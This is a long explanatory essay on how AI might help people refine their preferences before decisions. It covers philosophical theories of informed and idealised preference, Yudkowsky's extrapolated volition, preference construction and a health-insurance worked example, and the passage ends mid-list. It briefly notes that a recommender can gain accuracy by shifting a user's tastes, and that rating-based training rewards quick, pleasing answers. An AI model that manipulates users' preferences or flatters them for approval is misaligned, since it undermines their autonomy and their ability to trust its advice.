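# Using AI to refine individual and collective preferences before decisions

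## What it means to refine a preference before acting on it

Refining a preference means improving what a person wants before they act on it. That can mean correcting a mistake the preference is based on, working out how much one thing matters against another, or asking whether a goal is worth having at all. Economists and philosophers have long disagreed about how much a person's first answer should determine what others do for them. AI has made this disagreement practical because people now bring decisions of every size to AI systems, which can carry out a request as worded or help the person examine it first. Governments face the same choice when they ask citizens what they want. They can count the first answers or give people time and material to think.

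### Kinds of preference

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a subjective comparison in which an agent prefers X to Y. One person can hold several such comparisons about the same decision, and they may conflict. For example, a woman buying health insurance might ask an assistant for the plan with the lowest premium. That request is her *stated preference*, which is what a person says they want when asked, before any help with thinking it over.

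Her records suggest a different preference. For two years she has let her old plan renew without looking at it, and someone who knew only this would infer that she likes it best. A preference inferred from what a person chooses is a *revealed preference*. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson suggested that economists define preference by choice alone, without reference to mental states, but most never went that far.

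Suppose she then learns that a different plan would leave her with more money at the end of the year, and now wants that one. This is her *informed preference*, what a person wants once their relevant factual mistakes are corrected and the gaps in their knowledge are filled. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the economist Harsanyi gives the example of Ron, who has pneumonia and asks for medicine B because he falsely believes it works best. Medicine A is the effective one, so Ron's informed preference is for A. Harsanyi defines informed preferences strictly, as those a person would have with all the relevant information and full use of it. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) uses the same term for something less demanding, the choices people make after real training in the matter.

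The buyer goes home, talks to her sister, and finds that keeping her doctor matters more to her than the saving. Now she has a *considered preference*, one that a real person holds after reflecting, alone or with others. An *idealised preference* is what she would want under specified ideal conditions that no one may ever meet. The philosopher Richard Arneson's version requires thorough deliberation "with full pertinent information, in a calm mood, while thinking clearly" and without errors of reasoning. Nobody, including the buyer, knows what she would want in that state. Full-information theories treat what she would want then as the measure of what is good for her. She may also wish that she worried less about monthly bills. That wish is a *meta-preference*, a preference about her own preferences or how they should change.

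So she has six different wants, some of which may still lead to the same plan. If one customer chooses a plan for its premium and another chooses it because it covers a particular doctor, they look identical in the insurer's data until that doctor leaves the network.

### What the sum settles and what it leaves open

Plan A costs $200 a month and has a deductible of $6,000, the amount a patient pays for care each year before the insurer starts to pay. Plan B costs $350 a month and has a deductible of $1,000. The buyer expects to need $5,000 of care this year. Ignoring other charges, Plan A would cost her $2,400 in premiums plus the full $5,000 of care, or $7,400. Plan B would cost her $4,200 in premiums plus the $1,000 deductible, or $5,200.

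| Care she needs in the year | Total cost on A | Total cost on B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,400 | 4,200 |
| 1,000 dollars | 3,400 | 5,200 |
| 2,800 dollars | 5,200 | 5,200 |
| 5,000 dollars | 7,400 | 5,200 |

If she wanted a low premium because she wanted to spend little, the calculation corrects her belief about how to do that. This refinement is the easiest for an outsider to justify, because it relies on an aim she already has and arithmetic that anyone can check. She will probably accept it immediately. Some philosophers would even deny that it criticises her preference, since only her belief was wrong.

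Even so, the outsider has guessed both how likely the buyer is to need care and what she wants from a plan. If she will need either 5,000 dollars of care or none, B has the lower expected cost only when the chance of needing it is above 45 percent. And a buyer with no savings may care about the monthly bill itself, because she could not find 350 dollars in a bad month. In that case, her request contained no mistake.

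Now suppose that her doctor accepts plan A but not plan B. Keeping the doctor costs 2,200 dollars a year. She has to decide whether that is too much, and no further fact can settle it. Harsanyi grants that people must still decide which set of reasons matters more after they have answered every factual question. The philosopher Robert Nozick went further and held that deciding "not only weighs reasons, it (also) weights them". An outsider can tell her the price, describe how other patients got on after changing doctors, and point out that last year she refused to pay 500 dollars for the same thing. That refusal conflicts with her judgement if she now wants to pay 2,200 dollars, but the conflict doesn't show which judgement she should give up. If the outsider adds that no doctor is worth 2,200 dollars, he is replacing her weights with his own.

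Suppose, finally, that 4,000 of the 5,000 dollars would go on an optional operation, and she begins to doubt that she wants it. Without the operation, her expected care falls to 1,000 dollars and plan A becomes cheaper by 1,800. Her first request turns out to be right, but for a reason she did not have when she made it. Here she is revising an end, and an outsider has very little basis for correcting her. Followers of David Hume hold that a preference can be rationally criticised only for inconsistency or for resting on a false belief, so basic ends are beyond such criticism. Their critics reply that a preference can also fail by the standard of the person's own meta-preferences, as when a smoker would prefer not to want cigarettes. On either view, the outsider must appeal to something else the buyer wants or bring in a value of his own. Her later approval would do little, if anything, to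 justify his influence, because she would be judging by the wants he helped to change.

Ends and means are harder to separate in life than in the example. Harsanyi describes how people come to love for its own sake something they first took up as a means. An engineering student, for example, learns mathematics to do calculations and ends up fascinated by it. He thinks the same process can make earning money or keeping fit central to someone's life, against their own informed preferences. This blurring also makes the helper's job easier, because much that looks like an end rests on a belief. If the buyer wants the operation so that she can walk without pain, and physiotherapy would do that as well, she needs to learn that fact but doesn't need to change her goal. It makes sense to work through all such factual questions before anyone tries to change the goal.

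### The defects that refinement aims to cure

False beliefs are the most obvious reason a choice may not reflect what a person prefers. In surveys, American workers on average rated their employer's stock as less risky than a diversified fund, and Beshears and colleagues conclude that when a worker puts all her retirement savings into that stock, her choice probably reflects confusion as well as her tastes.

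A framing effect occurs when presenting the same options differently changes what people choose. Beshears and colleagues report a related effect at four companies that changed the default in their retirement plans. Six months after joining the firm, 25 to 43 percent of employees belonged to the plan when they had to sign up, compared with 86 to 96 percent when the company enrolled them unless they objected. Inertia probably explains much of that gap. Two other firms provide a clearer example, because they let employees join by accepting a single preselected contribution and investment mix while keeping all the old options open. Participation there rose by 10 to 22 percentage points.

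People also decide in haste. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026), a research note on AI tools for better decisions, lists choosing under pressure and missing information as main reasons people act against their considered values. But haste is sometimes sensible. Harsanyi's coffee drinker has never compared coffee with every other morning drink, and he would gain almost nothing by doing so. An assistant that questioned every coffee order would take up more time and effort than its help was worth.

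Inconsistent preferences can lose a person money. Suppose a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay ten cents for each swap she likes. If she keeps paying at every step, after three swaps she can end up with the stamp she started with, thirty cents poorer. Wants can also conflict over time. Beshears and colleagues describe a person who gives everything after today half weight. A task that takes 4 units of effort and brings 6 units of benefit a little later looks worthwhile in advance, when both are halved (−2 + 3 = 1). On the day itself the effort counts in full (−4 + 3 = −1), so she never does the task she sincerely planned to do. An observer cannot tell from her behaviour alone which of the two preferences reflects what she really wants.

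Weakness of will is a different problem, because the person may already have reflected on what they want. Harsanyi's smoker Jack has decided after much thought to quit, but he smokes anyway. At one company in Beshears and colleagues' review, two thirds of the employees surveyed thought they saved too little. A third of those planned to save more within two months, and almost none did. Better information does little for people in that position. Researchers used a two-page survey to teach employees about the matching money their employer would add to their savings, but those who weren't in the savings plan still did not join. Jack lacks a way to act on the preference he already has, so his case is not evidence that people need more deliberation.

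### The case for serving what people ask for

Someone can accept all of this and still think an assistant should do as it is told. One reason is respect for the buyer, who will live with the plan and has the right to choose badly. Once other people start deciding which of her wants count, paternalism is hard to avoid. Beshears and colleagues spend most of their paper on the gap between choices and true interests, yet write that if they had to choose between government paternalism and consumer autonomy, they would choose autonomy without hesitation.

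An assistant also becomes harder to hold accountable the further it moves from the words of a request, because its mistakes are harder to prove. If it enrols the buyer in plan A because she asked for the lowest premium, she can check that it did what she asked. She can't check this if it enrols her in plan B because she would have wanted B, since nobody can observe that preference. Harsanyi concedes that informed preferences are theoretical constructs, and there is no easy way to work out a person's idealised preferences from her actual ones.

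It also matters who does the refining. Beshears and colleagues share Friedrich Hayek and Milton Friedman's worry about arrogance and corruption in those who claim to know what people really want. Sellers also claim to know this, and good marketing partly explains how expensive index funds survive alongside others that track the same 500 American companies for a tenth of the fee. Forethought favours AI help with decisions, but warns that some tools similar to the ones it proposes constrain or manipulate people's choices.

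These are strong reasons not to choose for the buyer. They are much weaker reasons not to show her the sum and then do what she says, since she still makes the choice and has something to check. Acting on her first request is also less neutral than it sounds, because whoever wrote the website that lists plans by premium influenced what she asked for, just as the companies that set the savings defaults influenced what their employees "chose". Beshears and colleagues reach a similar position. They compare the proper adviser to a doctor, whose advice the patient may ignore, and suggest that governments should advise people only where several different measures of their interests agree.

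### What AI can do

In *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, the philosopher Villiger (2026) describes essentially three roles that AI might play in a decision. The first is to find or generate information. A system can look up both deductibles, check which plans the doctor accepts, and estimate next year's medical costs. This role suits mistaken beliefs about means, provided the information is right. In *Can AI help you shop for health insurance?*, a guide for American buyers, ChatGPT advises that low-premium "Bronze" plans are usually a poor choice before major surgery. The guide objects that the buyer can't know whether this rule of thumb holds for her until she adds in the premiums.

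AI can also predict preferences, skipping the reasoning and naming the option a person would presumably rank first, based on her past behaviour or data about other people. Film recommendations work this way. This saves her a lot of effort but gives her no reasons for the choice. Villiger notes the further problem that a recommender can become more accurate by changing a viewer's taste, since she may come to like the kind of film it keeps showing her.

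The third role is to prompt reflection. The system asks what she would miss if she changed doctors, or offers a view of the operation that she had not considered, and any insight that follows is her own. Of the three roles, this one comes closest to addressing trade-offs and ends. Villiger assumes favourable conditions throughout, with a rational user and a system that draws correct conclusions from its data. He also argues that AI cannot resolve a choice that the user's own values leave open, as happens in what philosophers call hard and transformative choices.

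A language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, learns from a large body of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write a fluent answer to almost any request. Developers then commonly adjust it using people's ratings of its answers. Raters judge an answer soon after reading it, so this training reflects their immediate approval more than the opinion they would hold a month later.

The buyer who asks for the lowest premium and gets a quick, friendly reply naming plan A may well rate it highly, because no medical bills have arrived yet. Forethought proposes assessing such tools later, after users have had time to think. The test would then be *reflective endorsement*, which means that a person, after reflection, approves of a preference or of the process that produced it. These later judgements are hard to collect, and Forethought concedes that people may not be good at telling in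 hindsight which help was worth having.

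## What a person would want if fully informed

Later approval is a slow test of whether someone's preference improved, because she has to live with the decision first. Philosophers who hold full-information theories instead use her idealised preference, which is what she would want if she were fully informed. This standard doesn't require waiting. If they are right, an AI system can aim at something other than her first request or its developer's opinion of how she should live. But they disagree about what the idealised version of her is like and what to ask that version.

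### Three definitions

Richard Brandt gave the most procedural account in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He counts a desire as rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person, without a therapist, repeatedly brings the relevant information to mind in "an ideally vivid way" and at the moments when it could make a difference. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare summarise Brandt's view as being that what is good for a person is the satisfaction of the desires that survive this process.

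Brandt limits the information to what is available, roughly the science of the person's own day and whatever else public evidence supports. He also excludes praise, reward and value-laden language, because he wants only facts and logic to change the person's desires. The method rests on his theory that people pick up many desires by association, and that repeated contact with the facts would wear away the associations they do not support. Suppose a man has avoided dogs since one bit him at the age of four, and he repeatedly pictures the hundreds of harmless dogs he has passed in the street. His aversion was irrational if this makes it fade. Brandt accepted that it counts as rational if it stays, however silly it looks to everyone else.

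Before his strict definition of informed preferences, Harsanyi drew a related distinction in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977) between the preferences a person shows in behaviour and his true preferences. True preferences are those he would have if he knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. Unlike Brandt, Harsanyi doesn't describe a process for reaching that state. He also excludes sadism, envy, resentment and malice from the preferences that count towards social welfare. This exclusion is a moral restriction on public decisions rather than a correction of error, since a spiteful person may know every relevant fact.

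In *Moral Realism* (1986), the philosopher Peter Railton starts with an actual person, A, and imagines A+, who is A with complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings and no faults in his reasoning about means. Railton asks what A+, if he were to find himself in A's actual condition and circumstances, would want A to want, rather than what A+ wants for himself. Philosophers call A+ an ideal advisor.

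### Lonnie and the glass of milk

Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable in a foreign country and craves a tall glass of milk. He is homesick, but he is also dehydrated, which people often cannot detect from how they feel. Milk is hard to digest and would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, the fully informed version of Lonnie, knows all this. He also knows how distasteful Lonnie would find clear liquids, but on balance he would still want Lonnie to want them.

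Becoming fully informed changes a person's needs, so what Lonnie-Plus wants for himself can be a poor guide to what is good for Lonnie. Suppose a clinic could tell Lonnie what is wrong with him. Lonnie badly needs a diagnosis, but Lonnie-Plus has no use for one because he already knows everything a doctor could tell him. If Lonnie-Plus's wants for himself set the standard, a visit to the clinic would have no value for Lonnie. Railton makes the same point about knowledge in general. A+ wants no more information, since there is none left to get, yet he may well want A to look for it. Under the advisor form, the standard is instead what the informed self would want for the actual person in his actual situation.

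Railton holds that facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and surroundings make the liquids good for him, and that the same facts explain why Lonnie-Plus recommends them. A competent pharmacist could find those facts without consulting any idealised being, so the theory is less exotic than it looks. Lonnie could even come to want the liquids by accident. Railton imagines that he drinks the milk, feels worse, buys a 7-Up because the sign catches his eye, and wakes up much better the next morning. After a few more trips he wants clear drinks whenever he is ill abroad, perhaps without ever learning why. Railton expects this kind of trial and error to make people ordinarily better judges of their own interests than third parties are. He adds that someone can live a normal life without ever recognising some of his most fundamental interests.

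Lonnie is an easy case, though, because he already wants to feel better. Lonnie-Plus only has to correct his belief about how, much as the sum did for the insurance buyer. Zhuang (2025) gives a harder case in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*. David, also miserable abroad, wants to turn on the radio and doesn't know about a music festival near his apartment. Zhuang asks what could make the festival good for David for its own sake. If it is good because David already loves music, then his good depends on his present state of mind, and Railton wanted it to be independent of that. If it is good because he would love music once fully informed, it is unclear why this should matter to a David who feels nothing for music now.

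Railton has a partial reply, because the facts that A+ consults include A's existing tastes and his ability to acquire new ones. Those facts would be different for a David who could come to love music in an evening than for one who never would. An adviser can use this reply to decide which facts to look at, but not how much weight to give a taste David could acquire against the tastes he has.

### From fallible wants to ideal ones

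Most people would accept that they want what is good for them and that they can be mistaken about what that is. These accounts all start from that thought and take a few more steps to reach an idealised self.

1. What is good for a person depends on what she herself cares about.
2. What she wants now can miss what is good for her.
3. So her good cannot simply be whatever she wants now.
4. When her wants miss, the cause is missing information, bad reasoning or a failure of imagination.
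5. So her good is what she would want for herself with those faults removed.

The first premise keeps the theory from becoming an official list of good things. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* traces desire-based theories to the intuition that the aims we use to judge someone's life must not be completely alien to her own. The second premise is hard to deny. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and the marriage would be doomed. The third step follows from the second.

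The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, which looks doubtful. A depressed man may know exactly how much he would enjoy an evening with his friends and still not want to go. Calling that a failure of imagination would make the premise true only by stretching the word "imagination" to cover whatever goes wrong.

There is also a gap before the conclusion, which the philosopher David Enoch described in 2005 using the example of a watch. People keep a watch's battery charged because they want it to show the right time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading *made* it that time, any reading would be correct and a dying battery would do no harm. Similarly, if a person's wants make things good for her, there seems to be no reason to improve those wants before using them to decide what is good for her. A reader quotes Enoch's passage in the comments on *Against utilitarianism*,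 the writer gwern's reconstruction of Sobel's earlier objections to full-information theories.

Sobel replies that a want is always for something, and a person may not know what that thing is like. If a man would love pineapple but has never tasted it, his indifference is hardly an attitude to its taste. Letting him try some ensures that he is judging pineapple and not his guess about it. This argument seems right, and it justifies helping people find out what their options are like. It does much less to justify making them calmer, cleverer or more consistent, though most idealised selves are all three.

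### Whether one mind can compare the lives

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel had earlier tried to show that the approach was "unworkable". To say which of several possible lives would be best for someone, her informed self has to know what living each one is like. He doubts that a description can convey this, so she would have to experience the lives, and one mind can only do that one life at a time.

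Suppose first that the informed self lives the lives one after another and remembers everything. By the time she lives as a woman who has never left her village, she has already spent forty years as a trader in Hong Kong. The villager's experience depends partly on knowing no other life, so the informed self cannot find out what it is like. Her opinion of the tenth life will also depend on the nine before it. Sobel therefore considers a second version, in which she gets amnesia before each life and recovers all her memories at the end. Now she experiences each life as its owner would, but she ends up remembering many verdicts, each of which made sense in the life that produced it. The trader and the villager, for example, pitied each other. Recovering both memories gives her no third position from which to weigh these verdicts, unless the shock of recovery happens to create one, and then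 it is hard to see why that position should have any authority.

Most of the replies gwern collects require less of the judge. In a 2006 thesis, Stephen Campbell has her compare the lives two at a time, as people do with ice cream flavours, and use a points system to resolve ties and circular rankings. He accepts a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise. Anton Tupa, also in 2006, denies that she needs to live the lives at all, because he cannot see how knowing what something is like is evaluative in any important sense. gwern thinks Sobel's argument needs a judge who never errs, so most of the problem goes away if she is allowed to make mistakes.

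That last reply works only for some versions of the theory. Her verdict can be roughly right if it is evidence about a good that exists independently of it, as it is for Railton. If the verdict itself makes one life better than another, it has nothing to approximate, and the problem Enoch raised with his watch example returns. An article co-written by crazy88 on a rationality forum relies on the same distinction when it argues that a machine could use idealisation to estimate what is good for someone, tolerating errors that would be fatal to a definition. One commenter there went further, holding that there are never too many voices, only as many as the hardware can model, and recommended a parliament of possible selves. But a parliament needs voting rules, and the selves may disagree about those too.

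A more modest reply is that some pairs of lives have no ranking. The theory can still be useful, just as "bald" is a useful word even though some heads are neither clearly bald nor clearly not. Railton already allows that A+ may find several sets of wants equally appealing. This is probably the best answer to Sobel, but it means the theory offers the least guidance on choices between very different lives, where many people would most like advice.

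### Whether the informed self is still her

Connie Rosati raised a related worry in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). What people take from information depends on their personality. A cautious woman might need some boldness to appreciate everything a life of mountaineering offers, and more patience to appreciate a life of scholarship. If the idealisation gives her every trait she needs, the person who ranks the lives may no longer be her. Even if it is her in some strict sense, Rosati asks why the actual woman should care what such a being wants for her.

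Railton's advisor form makes this less troubling, since people accept advice from others all the time. But they usually have grounds for trust, because they know the advisor's record or can follow the advisor's reasons. The woman has fewer such grounds the more her informed self differs from her.

Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of Good*, argues that the same facts can be represented vividly in more than one way, and that different ways may leave a person with different desires. The insurance buyer who was unsure about her operation could watch a film of a surgeon at work or one of a former patient climbing the stairs without pain. Both are accurate and vivid. If the first puts her off the operation and the second makes her want it, Brandt needs to say which is the *ideally* vivid representation, and Velleman doubts that there is one.

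She could watch both, but then the order and number of viewings may matter, especially in a procedure that works by repetition. Railton hoped that a large change in belief would amount to a series of small ones whose order makes no final difference, but he conceded that this is "a big 'if'". He also noted that merely reflecting on one's preferences tends to affect the preferences one then expresses. He thought this called for caution rather than scepticism, just as scientists allow for instruments that disturb what they measure.

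Sobel's strangest objection is that the ideal self might pity or despise the actual one. Many people say they would rather die than live with severe brain damage. A being who knew everything might feel the same about shrinking back into an ordinary human mind, and might sincerely advise death. Gwern calls this anthropomorphism, which is a little quick when the being started out as a human. A better defence is Railton's wording, which concerns what the ideal self (A+) would want if he were in the place of the actual self (A), not how he feels about becoming A again. But Railton himself allows that A+ may be psychologically unable to put his present desires aside. If we stipulate that he can, A+ is no longer just A with more information, because somebody has designed him to give a certain kind of answer.

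### Extrapolating everyone at once

AI researchers have taken up that design problem. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) asked what the first AI powerful enough to reshape the world should try to do. He did not trust the programmers, including himself, to write down the right moral principles, so he wanted the AI to work out what humanity would want under better conditions and start from there.

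He begins with one man, Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for A and his *volition* is for B, and that handing him A would not really help him. The full proposal extends this in stages. The AI works out what people would want if they:

- knew more, as when Fred learns which box holds the diamond;
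- thought faster, so that someone with an elaborate plan for reaching a banana would have found the simple one that another week of thought would have shown him;
- were more the people they wished they were, so that if Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it, the killing drops out of his volition;
- had grown up farther together, because people form their values by arguing and living with one another and not alone in a padded cell.

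Under further clauses, the AI should count only those desires that a person would want it to count, and it should be able to rewrite its own method if people would want a different one. Yudkowsky therefore calls the proposal an *initial dynamic*. Its first job is to find out what procedure people would prefer, which might not involve extrapolating anyone's wishes at all. He kept this idea in his later *What I Think, If Not Why*, where the AI overlays the possible reflective equilibria of the whole species and outputs new code to replace itself.

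The AI uses three quantities to judge how far to trust an extrapolation. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when Fred has a 30 percent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when Fred won't want the banana if he gets it but will complain if he doesn't get it. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the present Fred. At short distance he would readily agree once he heard the explanation, at medium distance he would need a long education first, and at long distance he would find the result incomprehensible.

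The AI then looks for coherence across people. This is not a majority vote, since a strong, settled wish held by 10 percent of humanity could counter a weak and muddled one held by 60 percent. Yudkowsky also made the AI readier to hear "no" than "yes". If our distant future selves would probably place a huge value on cheesecake for reasons we cannot grasp, that may be a good reason to stop people destroying cheesecakes, but it is a poor reason to fill everyone's life with them. (He had second thoughts about building such rules in from the start, since people might prefer others.)

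Yudkowsky's proposal would give a very powerful AI something useful to do only if people's extrapolated wishes converge, at least in part. He did not take that for granted. Where wishes diverge, his AI would leave options open, and if the result is too chaotic, it would stop visibly and safely. He cites moral progress, such as the end of segregated buses in America, as a reason to extrapolate at all. This is thin evidence for convergence, because people who came to agree about one injustice might still disagree about most other things. Someone must also decide who counts as part of humanity before the extrapolation begins.

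### Many procedures and no referee

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had treated some form of idealisation as his best guess about the nature of value, but in 2021 he argued that it cannot provide the single authoritative standard its supporters hope for. He imagines a fully informed version of himself, which would need something like a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with intricate flowing machines that compute something humans have no concept for. The ordinary Joe would rather create happy puppies, but galaxy Joe tells him that would be a terrible mistake. Galaxy Joe might be seeing something precious that Joe cannot see, or he might have turned into an alien while becoming fully informed, and Carlsmith asks whether anything settles which it is.

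Smaller cases raise the same difficulty. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods or bad logic but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who learns this would call the change brainwashing, but after reading the novel she would say it had opened her eyes. It is unclear whether the ideal version of her would have read it. The theory takes the output of the procedure to be the truth about her values, so there is no independent truth to check either judgment against.

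Carlsmith considers three ways of choosing the procedure. One is to hope that the facts determine which is best, and full information is the natural candidate. But different routes to full information may lead to different values, as a follower of Hume should expect. If what a person knows now can't settle how she should rank her basic ends, it is odd to expect that knowing everything would.

One could let a person choose the procedure for idealising her preferences by her present attitudes. But she may be as torn about procedures as about everything else, and this approach treats her current views on method as infallible, when she might well reconsider a method after seeing which cherished value it would make her give up. Or one could use the procedure she would choose if idealised, but this is circular, because idealising her already requires a procedure. It also sets the bar too low, because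 a person brainwashed into caring only about paperclips may endorse the brainwashing.

He concludes that hypothetical selves are advisers, and that the actual person has to decide which of them to trust and how far. Some people would still bet that all good procedures lead to the same place. They argue that if this is right, trusting your present convictions is a mistake, and if the procedures lead to different places, you lose nothing by following one of them. That holds for someone with few settled values, but someone who already cares deeply about a thing can lose it by deferring to a procedure she had no particular reason to follow.

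This argument matters less for everyday purposes than it might seem to. Carlsmith grants that hardly any plausible version of himself would devote its resources to eating bricks or torturing cats, so these would still be mistakes for him. The verdict on Lonnie's milk also holds, since he would learn about dehydration under every sensible procedure. The argument is a problem for the claim that idealisation gives one right answer to a conflict between things a person values for their own sake.

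### Keeping the step short

Idealising a person risks changing her, so Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, idealises her as little as possible. He observes that people have few of their preferences in mind at any moment, and that a friend's question or an item on television brings up others. He calls such a prompt a hypothetical, and he wants to know what the person would think in response, whether or not she says anything.

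In Armstrong's notation, a person responding to a prompt uses a mental model *M* of some situation and makes a judgement *J* within it, comparing two sets of possible states. The sign of *J*(*S*, *S*′) shows which she prefers and its size shows how strongly. For example, *S* might be a situation in which a friend believes a false rumour, and *S*′ the same situation without the false belief. If she values honesty, *J*(*S*, *S*′) might be −1. He then defines a function *f* on all the short prompts that could reach her within some period, say a week. It assigns to each prompt the model and judgement it would call up if it came first. Nobody can put all those prompts to a real person, so the AI's task is to estimate *f*.

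The short period and the rule that each prompt comes first both limit how far the AI can change her while finding out what she thinks. The prompts may still raise matters that are new to her, such as an unfamiliar philosophical puzzle or whether a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights. Armstrong calls these *one-step hypotheticals* and considers them a tentative first step of Yudkowsky's extrapolation. They cover what she would think on meeting a new problem, but not what she would think if she were smarter.

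This avoids galaxy Joe, but the contradictions remain. Armstrong expects her answers to vary with the wording and the timing, especially her answers to unfamiliar questions. He treats this pattern of variation as information about her, which is reasonable, but someone still has to decide what to do when two wordings produce opposite judgements. Her first reaction to a hard question is also not obviously closer to what she cares about than her opinion a month later. The method protects her from the AI's influence partly by leaving out the slow thinking that the other accounts were designed to capture.

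### The rational agent underneath

In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticise economists' version of the idealised self. They argue that much of behavioural welfare economics treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent inside a psychological shell that distorts its choices. On this view, the economist's job is to remove the errors and recover the coherent preferences underneath, a process they call preference purification.

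Infante and colleagues' test case is a cafeteria where customers tend to take whatever is at the front of the display. One man takes cake when the cake is in front and fruit when the fruit is. They imagine a counterpart, SuperReasoner, who has the man's feelings plus complete information, unlimited powers of reasoning and perfect self-control. If the man's choice changes because of a mistake, SuperReasoner would choose the same dessert both times. But if cake just looks more tempting close up, SuperReasoner feels that too, and there is no error for his reasoning to correct. To conclude that the man "really" prefers fruit, an economist has to assume that the man had a stable preference all along, and psychology gives little support for that assumption.

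This critique applies less to Brandt than to the economists, because he predicts how a process would affect a desire and doesn't assume that the person already has a finished set of preferences to uncover. It also doesn't apply to cases like Ron's, where a preference for medicine B rested on a false belief about what it does. It counts against inferring that one of a person's choices is the mistake because her choices are inconsistent, which is easy to do without noticing.

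### What an AI adviser could take from this

Railton's question is directly useful when an assistant recommends an insurance plan. The assistant should recommend a plan that suits the buyer's patience, savings and dislike of paperwork, rather than the plan a tireless reader with perfect foresight would buy for itself. The buyer might strongly dislike a ninety-page policy document and a form for every claim, which such a reader would not mind.

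An adviser can also take distance into account. Yudkowsky thought that a person helping a friend should never extrapolate the friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily agree to, and that "I've heard the argument and I still disagree" settles the matter. He did not apply this rule to a machine with a genie's powers. He thought that a machine that warned Fred and then granted a wish that killed him would not be helping. But an assistant that compares insurance plans is much more like the friend than the genie. It too can require less certainty for a warning than for a recommendation.

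Shemmer (2011) argues for a further limit in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*. My informed self cannot want me to want something that it would be irrational for me to want, and whether a desire is rational for me depends on how I could come to have it. So what my informed self could reasonably want for me is limited by what it could reliably convey to me. If this is right, an AI system with excellent grounds for plan B is not yet speaking for the buyer's informed self when it cannot convey any of those grounds to her, not even good reason to trust its forecasts. Velleman's point also suggests an easy check. The system can present the same facts in two accurate forms and, if her choice flips, tell her so instead of reporting her last answer.

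None of these accounts justifies a system in telling someone what she *really* wants when her basic ends conflict. More data and computing power would help it find out that Lonnie is dehydrated, but not whether the altruist's ideal self reads the novel, or whether the trader or the villager had the better life. A developer who trains a system to serve "what users would want on reflection" has already decided how long those users reflect, what they learn and in what order. Users can object to those decisions only if the developer publishes them.

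## Choices where there is no settled preference to uncover

Lonnie already wanted to feel better, so the advice to drink clear liquids was right for him. Sometimes, though, a person has no settled preference for advice to serve. The insurance buyer may never have considered whether keeping her doctor is worth 2,200 dollars a year, and if an assistant asks her, she may decide on the spot. Psychologists call forming a preference during the decision *preference construction*.

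### Finding a preference and making one

The psychologist Paul Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), argued that people often construct preferences when asked about them. Much of his evidence comes from preference reversals. If people had fixed rankings, two equivalent ways of asking should produce the same answer, but often they don't. In the classic experiments, many people chose a bet with a good chance of a small win over a long shot at a large one, yet put a higher price on the long shot. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review similar results, including a framing effect in which people favour a medical treatment more when told its survival rate than when told its death rate. They conclude that asking for a preference influences how it forms.

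These results don't show that nobody has settled preferences. *Values and preferences*, a review article by Warren and colleagues, points out that whether people construct their preferences depends on what "constructed" means. If it only means that context makes a difference, people always construct them. That sense is too loose to help an adviser, because even a firm preference can shift slightly with mood and wording. The adviser needs to know whether the person had any answer before the question was asked.

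A preference that someone forms while making a decision may also not last. Simon et al. (2008) suggest that people construct preferences to serve the decision at hand, without committing to them for later ones. If an assistant stored the buyer's answer about her doctor and used it to renew her plan next year, it might be relying on a preference she no longer has.

This limits what an AI system can claim. If the buyer already has a stable view, "You would prefer plan B" is a prediction that evidence can show to be false. If she has no view, the same sentence may help create the preference it describes, and her later approval will not reveal that it did. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which people came to value the option they had chosen more and the one they had rejected less, most often when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. So a system might look accurate a month later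 whichever plan it had recommended. It could honestly claim that its facts were correct and that it left her free to choose the other plan, but not that it had found out what she wanted.

### When there is a best option to find

Villiger sorts choices by whether the person could in principle rank the options. He calls a choice easy if she could. She estimates how good each possible outcome would be for her, multiplies that by its probability, and adds up the results to get each option's expected value. The rational choice is the option with the highest expected value. An easy choice can still take time, because she may have to reflect before she knows how much an outcome matters to her.

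AI makes this process faster and more accurate. With a better weather forecast, for example, a person carries an umbrella on fewer sunny days. A system can also point out an outcome she had missed, such as an allergic reaction to shellfish, which Villiger puts at roughly 3 percent for someone who doesn't know whether they are allergic. But someone who sensibly stops searching at the first good enough restaurant can end up with a worse one if the system adds mediocre places to her list in no particular order. Her preferences are also harder to predict when the options are less alike. Her viewing history helps a lot in predicting which of two films she would pick, but very little in predicting whether she would rather watch a film or clean the bathroom.

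Even when one option is best for someone, she may know too little to say what she wants. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) gives the example of a new hiker buying boots. She can state her size and budget, but she has never heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread, which affects what ground she can safely walk on. She couldn't usefully answer a question about lug depth, so the agent has to teach her about it before asking.

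Their model of such users, CoPref, gives each simulated shopper a hidden target item. For any feature *f*, the value she prefers is whatever value the target has. At turn *t*, however, she has formed preferences about only some features, and this set is her preference state, *S*<sub>t</sub>. The agent enlarges the set in a way that depends on the kind of feature:

- *Search features*, such as price, need only a question.
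- *Experience features* need examples, because she knows what she likes when she sees it.
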